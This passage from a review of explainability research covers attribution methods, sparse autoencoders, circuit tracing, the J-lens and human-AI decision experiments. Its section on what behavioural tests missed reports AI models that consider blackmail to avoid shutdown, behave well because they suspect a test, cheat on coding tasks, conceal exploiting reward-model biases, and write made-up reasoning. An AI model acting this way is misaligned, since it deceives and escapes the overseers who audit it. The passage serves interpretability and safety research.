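Here $G$ is the group of models, $g$ is any model in it, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are randomly drawn examples, and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The symbol "sup" means the highest value that models in the group can reach or approach, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the random examples and signs. If the models that remain after an explanation can still match random labels as well as before, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model treats other cases. For example, "your score was 0.2 because the model gave you 0.2" is perfectly faithful but rules out no behavior on other cases.

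The results depend on what the user already knows about the model.

| Explanation | Not informative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable (smooth enough to have a gradient everywhere) | There are known limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
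| Anchor, a rule that usually gives the same decision | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual found by a quick search | Continuous, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the score has a known maximum steepness and the user also sees the counterfactual's score |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP considers how the model behaves far from the applicant. However, her SHAP values depend only on the average score and the scores of people who match her exactly on at least one feature. A very deep tree can score everyone else in almost any way without changing her SHAP values.

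A developer can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing local stability, which is a limit on how fast the explanation changes within a stated radius of the applicant. For gradients, this is enough even when the user knows only that the model's steepness is limited. Repeating one applicant's explanation with new random seeds would not establish this, because the guarantee is about neighbouring applicants.

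The paper's title slightly overstates its results. A rule with no exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, and so is a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one, because both describe a whole region instead of a single point. If the nearest applicant with a different outcome is some distance away, everyone closer must get the same decision. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

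They also consider the objection that a local explanation only has to explain one decision, not reveal anything about the rest of the model. They reply that one can judge an explanation method only by how its explanations relate to each other, and that all practical methods examine the model's behaviour at other points anyway. This reply is fairly convincing for attributions, but less so for counterfactuals. An applicant who learns that she would have been accepted with an income of £45,000 has learned something definite and useful, even though it does not count as informative here. She can't infer that £46,000 would also be enough unless she knows that a higher income never lowers the score.

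Some accurate image classifiers have slopes that change only slowly, so useful models may be simple enough to meet the conditions for gradients. But Günther and colleagues determine only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is, and a tiny reduction in flexibility would be of little use to a doctor. They still doubt that current methods are suitable for auditing or regulation without further guarantees.

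The entry on uninformative explanations has the firmest evidence of the five. It is labelled "proved", and also "measured" for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The proofs apply to users who have only the explanation and weak knowledge of the model, so an engineer who can run the model thousands of times is in a much better position than an applicant who has only a letter explaining the decision.

### How two measures of faithfulness can disagree

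An agreed test would help with all of these problems, but researchers have many tests and no rule for choosing between them. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that about 17% of the papers they counted proposed a new way to evaluate explanations. Krishna and colleagues note that existing measures often require something users lack, such as the true importance of each input or enough access to retrain the model.

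Insertion and deletion are two popular measures of faithfulness. Both use the explanation's ranking of the inputs by importance. In insertion, the tester adds the inputs to an empty baseline one at a time, starting with the most important. In deletion, the tester removes them from the full example in the same order. If the explanation is faithful, the model's score should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion.

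Suppose a model gives 0.6 points for good income, good savings or both, and 0.4 points for a good repayment record. For an applicant with all three, method A ranks them in the order income, record, savings, and method B in the order record, income, savings.

| Inputs added or removed | Insertion, method A | Insertion, method B | Deletion, method A | Deletion, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
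| One | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Method A scores better on insertion because income adds the most on its own. Method B scores better on deletion because nothing can replace the repayment record, whereas removing income changes nothing while the applicant still has savings. Insertion measures how well a method finds sufficient inputs, and deletion measures how well it finds necessary ones. Neither measure is wrong, but a paper that reported only one could make either method look better, depending on which it reported.

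Similar conflicts appear in real tests. In *qZACH-ViT*, the explanation method RISE does well on measures that change parts of the image, yet its maps barely change, by cosine similarity, when the researchers randomise the model's weights. The paper therefore treats the good scores with caution. RISE's ranking of image regions does change, so this could be another case where cosine similarity fails to reflect a difference.

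Several measures can be better than one if it is clear what each is for. Deletion probably suits someone who wants to know what an applicant could lose without being refused, and insertion suits someone who wants the fewest facts that would be enough to accept her. Few papers state a purpose precisely enough to choose between the two. The evidence that definitions and tests are missing is "measured", from the count of papers and the conflicting test results, and "reported by users", since many practitioners do not know how to check an explanation's quality. The count is the weakest part of the evidence, because a language model produced it.

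## Limits on explaining large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred decisions. Feature attribution can show which words in the question influenced one of those decisions, but not the steps that led from those words to the decision. Researchers can look for these steps in the model's internal computations, where the main problem is incomplete coverage (entry 5), or in the reasons the model writes down, which may be unreliable (entry 6).

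### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) attributes neurons' mixed responses partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and must represent six topics. Four neurons form six pairs, so each topic can have its own pair.

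| Topic | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Law | 1 and 2 |
| Music | 1 and 3 |
| Chemistry | 1 and 4 |
| Football | 2 and 3 |
| Cooking | 2 and 4 |
| Tax | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 now responds to three unrelated topics: law, music and chemistry. The network can still distinguish the topics as long as only one is active. But a text about law and tax would activate all four neurons, as would a text about music and cooking, so the network could not distinguish the two texts. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once. Real networks have thousands of neurons with varying strengths of activity, so they can represent far more concepts with less confusion. A person who looks at one neuron, however, still sees a mixture of concepts.

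### Rewriting activations as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes a layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces for one token, and rewrites them as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed pattern of activity that ideally corresponds to one concept. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active for any token.

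For activations $x$, the autoencoder calculates

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $f$ lists the strength of every feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is the pattern for one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise the loss

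$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually keep the columns of $W_d$ at a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the patterns larger.

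The penalty also distorts the features that remain. If the activations contain one feature with a true strength of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$. This is lowest at $f = 0.9$, so the autoencoder understates the feature by a tenth. A feature with a true strength below 0.1 disappears. Partly because of such side effects, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a new design in the 2024 paper *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

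The difference between the activations $x$ and the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the part of the activations that the features leave out. Researchers cannot interpret this part, and even a small error can matter because the loss measures only its size. For example, an autoencoder could preserve information about a text's grammar almost perfectly but lose a faint signal that the text is a threat.

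Even a good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data made from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The share may differ for a real language model, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that training finds the true features by default.

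Average readability scores for features can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which most features each detect one pair of words, while a few unreadable ones do all the reconstruction. If 99,000 features were perfectly readable and 1,000 were not, the average would be high even though the readable features explained nothing. They recommend also calculating an average that gives more weight to frequently active features.

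### Google DeepMind's comparison with simpler probes

An imperfect set of features could still be useful. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder finds features without labels.

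The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 requests, then tested them on 1,014 similar requests and 3,850 that differed from the training data, including harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless ones that looked harmful. They expected the autoencoder to do well on the unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful features would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

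Instead, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, meaning a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they fitted it and did well on similar requests, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which shows how much relevant information the reconstruction error contains.

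| Requests | Linear probe's score on the activations | Loss with the original autoencoder | Loss after extra training on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.0 | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| Similar requests | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar requests | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The missing information mattered for unfamiliar requests but hardly at all for familiar ones. A loss of 0.048 means the probe would rank a harmless request above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs instead of about 0.1%. A developer who checked the autoencoder only on familiar data would have missed most of this loss.

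Defenders of autoencoders can point out that Smith and colleagues used one to clean their data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe would probably have learned the same useless pattern, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoder contributed. They can also argue that harmful intent may be a vague mixture of concepts that no single feature should capture, though that would make it surprising that a linear probe generalises so well.

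Another group tested autoencoders on many more datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. It also reports that simple methods found accidental patterns in datasets about as well as autoencoders did, which weakens the first reply. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were misled by promising results that disappeared when they looked for a stronger method to compare them with. They also warn that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

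The best remaining defence of autoencoders is that they might reveal a problem nobody suspected, whereas a probe can find only what someone has thought to label. Tests of known concepts do not measure this. Smith and colleagues accept this point and still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring strange behaviour. But they gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, reasoning that if autoencoders were a major advance, it would not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

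### Tracing a computation from prompt to answer

A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them, so Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing to find out. It uses a transcoder to replace the parts of the model that process each token. An autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, while a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features describe steps in a computation. The penalty in the transcoder's loss levels off as a feature becomes stronger, which should reduce the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

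The transcoder only approximates the original model. In a small 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. These cases were fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The outputs then match exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the mechanisms may still differ.

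An attribution graph is a diagram in which arrows show how strongly one feature affects another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, but leaves the graph explaining 20% less of the model's behaviour.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the first extended use of the method on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. To check the Texas step in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and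 the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is difficult to quantify precisely, and it rests on their judgement of prompts they chose, so another team might get a rather different figure. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate should not be read as the share of the model that the method explains.

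One known cause of failure is that the method copies the attention patterns, so a graph can show that the model used a particular word but not why it used that word instead of another. Other missing steps may be in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if an audit with these tools found nothing wrong, this would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

They compare the method to a microscope, which is valuable for its discoveries even if it doesn't show everything. This defence is fair, because the successful cases establish that particular mechanisms exist, especially where changing a feature in the original model had the predicted effect. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since replicated and extended the work, so it no longer depends on one company's software. But an auditor needs more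 than examples, because the important mechanism may be at work on a prompt for which the method fails.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

A newer method covers less of the model but is much cheaper to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that a model could express in words, whether or not it does so. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$ it uses the matrix

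$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the layer's activations at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a tiny change in the first would alter the second. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over token positions and 1,000 varied prompts. Activity may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt, and averaging keeps only the general tendency.

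To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix the model uses to score possible tokens. This produces a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model write, now or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and "Soccer" appeared in the list just before the model wrote it. When they replaced the activations for soccer with those for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

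The two sports could have been a lucky example, so Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger test with a control. They split the activity for each concept into the part that the J-lens can describe and the rest. The describable part made up only 6–7% of the variance in the activity. Swapping one concept's describable part for another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

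The part of the model's activity that the J-lens describes never accounts for more than 10% of the total variance, but its importance depends on the task. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts fell sharply, to near zero with the strongest suppression. The J-lens therefore describes a small part of the activity that is unusually important for reasoning, and almost none of the routine processing.

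Its readings are also rather crude. The basic version can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attempt to plant instructions in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. A reading that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

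Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. *J-Space*, an explanatory article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model. This suggests that the basic reading works outside Anthropic's models, but it is far from an independent test of the main findings.

### Testing the reasons a model writes

Reading a model's chain of thought is easier than any of these methods. Researchers can test whether the chain of thought is reliable by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular answer, such as a note that an expert prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, so an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

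Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those cases. It appears to acknowledge the hint's influence 30% of the time. But models sometimes change their answers between runs. If four of the switches would have happened without the hint, and the model mentioned the hint in none of those four, the rate for switches the hint caused is 12 out of 36, or 33%.

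*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports tests of whether models mention a hint in their chain of thought when they have used it to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, so these figures are a historical baseline rather than an estimate for current models. They do show that a plausible chain of thought can omit something that changed the answer.

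The test covers only influences that the researchers thought of planting, and a model that mentions a hint may still misstate how much the hint affected its answer. Using a simple hint also takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write about it. One could reasonably argue that a long, complicated plan would be harder to leave out.

Circuit tracing can show when a model's written working differs from the computation inside it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got the answer 4. The model cannot work out that cosine directly. The trace showed that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to fit it.

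Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64. For this problem, the graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer. The same model can therefore write reasoning that describes its computation in one case and made-up reasoning in another, and both can look equally convincing. The researchers acknowledge that their examples were artificial and that they already suspected what they would find.

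There is also newer evidence that models can rely on their written reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the activity that the J-lens describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out the steps than if it had to answer directly. They infer that the model uses the written steps to store intermediate results it would otherwise have to hold internally. This helps people who read chains of thought, because steps that the model needs are harder to omit. It doesn't show that the model will mention every influence on its answer, since a model can write out a necessary calculation without mentioning a hint.

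### What behavioural tests missed

Auditors would benefit most from finding problems that these methods reveal and ordinary tests miss. Gurnee and colleagues report one such problem in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which would look like a perfect result in a behavioural test. But the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. The model also often wrote that it was being tested.

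The researchers then suppressed the activity for a set of such words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on treating the situation as a test, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The 7% is not an estimate of how often the unmodified model would attempt blackmail in real life, because suppressing this activity changes the model.

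Two other cases involve models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer coding work. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and read its activity at the start of each answer. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared prominently, while a comparison model without this training showed almost none. Half of the requests had no test to cheat on, so nothing in the task itself suggested deception.

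The other model had learned to tailor its answers to known biases in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Both of Anthropic's methods detected the aim. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts when they removed the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance that the model would add an unwanted rhyme to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens and found the words "reward" and "bias" even when the request was unrelated to either.

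These successes are impressive, but the researchers already knew what the two models had learned, so they knew which words or features would be significant. An auditor without that knowledge who saw "fake" in a reading would have to decide whether the model was planning a deception or merely writing fake data to test a program. Tracing can also miss the main cause of an output. In the second case, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mainly through pathways that did not depend on the bias features, so an auditor who followed only those features would have missed those pathways.

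Smith and colleagues' linear probe is less exciting than the newer methods but perhaps more immediately useful. It detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even when they were disguised in unfamiliar ways, and it did not require understanding the rest of the model. A probe is probably the better choice for a known danger with good labelled examples. The newer methods are more valuable when nobody knows what to look for, but their failure rate is also hardest to estimate in those cases. That uncertainty is one reason researchers disagree about how much safety should rely on interpretability.

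### What has improved since 2024

The evidence for incomplete coverage is "measured", and the limitation has shrunk in one important respect, because researchers can now follow some intermediate steps in commercial models and change them to check the explanation. The work has also become faster. Lindsey and colleagues can usually understand a successful graph within one or two hours, though checking it takes longer. A J-lens reading needs only one prepared matrix per layer.

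Gurnee and colleagues still cannot predict whether a given task will use the activity that their method reads. They also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass this activity, as routine language processing does. Until researchers can estimate how much relevant computation a method misses, finding no problem with it will remain weak evidence that no problem exists.

The evidence that models' stated reasoning is unreliable is also "measured". Researchers can now sometimes check the reasons a model writes against what happened inside it, as they did with the invented cosine, but those reasons have not become dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, or how well overseers can detect problems by reading its reasoning, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

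Changes in model design could make this worse. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, in Astra. They worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, not necessarily that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. Without readable reasoning, overseers would depend much more on methods that examine a model's internals, which still miss an unknown share of the computation.

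## Whether explanations help people decide

Someone who reads an explanation, whether a heat map or a language model's written reasoning, usually has a decision to make, such as whether to accept a diagnosis. The explanation may not improve that decision, and may even make it worse (entry 8). It may also suit someone else's needs rather than theirs (entry 9). Researchers have run many experiments on the first problem but have rarely tested the second directly.

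### How the experiments work

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly divide people into three groups and give them all the same cases, such as X-rays to diagnose. One group decides alone, another sees an AI's advice, and the third sees the advice with an explanation. Researchers measure the explanation's effect by comparing the people who saw it with those who saw only the advice. Comparing them with people who decided alone would measure the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

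Overall accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its right answers and reject half of its wrong ones, so they decide 64 + 10 = 74 cases correctly. Explanations make people trust the AI more, so they accept 90% of its right answers but reject only 30% of its wrong ones, which gives 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions. Their accuracy rises by four points, although they catch four fewer of the AI's 20 errors. If the AI were right about only 50 cases, the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy from 65% to 60%.

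The most important measure is how often people reject an AI's wrong advice. Researchers also need to know how often people accept its correct advice, since someone who rejected all advice would catch every error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate.

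### People who receive wrong advice

Many early experiments could hardly detect over-reliance, because the AI was so much better than the participants that trusting it was nearly always wise. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one such experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews. Explained advice raised people's accuracy from 51.1% to 74.6%, but the AI alone was more accurate still, at 87.0%.

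Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and the other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

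For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

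Poor explanations do not seem to be the reason for the lack of benefit, because people given explanations of reviews prepared by an expert did not make significantly better decisions than people given the AI's own explanations. Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

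Volunteers judging beer reviews have little at stake, so it matters whether professionals do better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each clinician then saw advice from a standard model on three patients and from a deliberately biased model on three others. About half also saw heat maps.

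| Source of advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps could have done slight harm or considerable good. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have made up for only about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased advice.

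The heat maps contained a useful clue. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older, and its maps highlighted signs of age such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the highlighted areas were outside the lungs. This failure differs from unfaithfulness because the map showed roughly what the model had used. Clinicians still had to recognise that a model relying on bones was a poor guide to pneumonia. They had only six cases to get used to the advice, and could not order another test or ask a colleague, as they might in a hospital.

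Technical training does not necessarily protect people from being misled by explanations either. Bansal and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when considering whether to deploy them. Kaur and colleagues measured the trust that data scientists reported, which is weaker evidence about decisions than a count of errors.

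### When a language model argues for its answer

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and that argument is perhaps more persuasive than a heat map. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person judged a model's answers to eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could not look anything up. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems.

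| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% |

The figures for rejected answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were wrong. People who saw the full reasoning were as accurate as people who saw both sides. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones, while seeing both sides seems to have helped people accept right answers and catch wrong ones.

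Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is plausible, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 47% to 53% amounts to about six judgements. Both that rise and the fall to 42% could easily be chance. The rise of about 15 points in accepting right answers is somewhat less likely to be chance. They also claim that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", but they define this as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

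Another experiment with language models had a much better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only an AI's answers to LSAT questions got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right. People with explanations agreed with correct advice more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and more often answered correctly despite wrong advice (47.5% against 27.5%). These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people did better than the AI when they saw explanations and worse when they saw only its answers. The published statistics suggest that the sample was small, perhaps 80 to 90 people across four groups.

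One likely reason the results differ is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of an argument with the passage and notice where it goes wrong. Someone who has forgotten the relevant physics can't check an argument about a physics problem this way, and Palod and colleagues chose their participants partly for that reason.

But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations produced no gain. These explanations were at most two sentences long, and the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A longer argument may give readers more chances to find a flaw. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the comparison group saw the AI's confidence.

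### Explanations that people can check

Results from medicine also suggest that explanations work better when they give people something specific to check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compares three kinds of explanation for an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. The first let radiologists verify individual lesions, which exposed errors about those lesions but not errors in how the AI combined them into a stage. Radiologists trusted the second most, because it matched their clinical reasoning, and often distrusted the third, an abstract visualisation. A hospital that chose the most trusted explanation might therefore go without the one that best exposes wrongly identified lesions.

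People can benefit even from the explanation of a wrong answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* included tasks that both the AI and unaided people got wrong. On these tasks, seeing an explanation of the AI's answer shifted people's judgement towards the right one, apparently because it made them reconsider the evidence rather than trust the AI more.

An explanation also has to contain information that the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examines two older experiments and reports that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive text. The explanations helped much less when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people already knew. This fits how people performed without help, when they could barely tell fake hotel reviews from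 real ones but most could judge whether a beer review was positive or negative.

Time pressure and attitudes to AI also affect how people use its advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also reports over-reliance in some studies, particularly when people found explanations very reassuring or were short of time. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, compares four commonly studied influences on clinicians. The AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI had more consistent effects than explanations did. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore prevent more errors by improving the model than by adding explanations.

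### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Individual experiments differ widely, so an average might be more reliable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by how much performance varies within the groups (the standard deviation).

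People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and this advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

This is the most encouraging recent finding about explanations, but it is weaker than it looks. The comparison is mostly between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they say the results do not establish causes. They also measured overall performance, which can improve even if people reject fewer wrong answers. The automated method adds some uncertainty because the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

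Short experiments may underestimate what explanations can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by the same team as *AutoAnalysis*. Typically, participants had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. The median number of cases was 30. People in such a study cannot learn which explanations accompany bad advice, whereas a radiologist who uses a tool for a year may learn this from later test results.

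When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (*g* = 0.30), but the 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none randomized who received it.

In an experiment, Bansal and colleagues told people after every answer whether it was right. People with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations. Positive results from studies that provide both feedback and explanations may therefore owe little to the explanations. An experiment that randomly varied both over several months could settle this.

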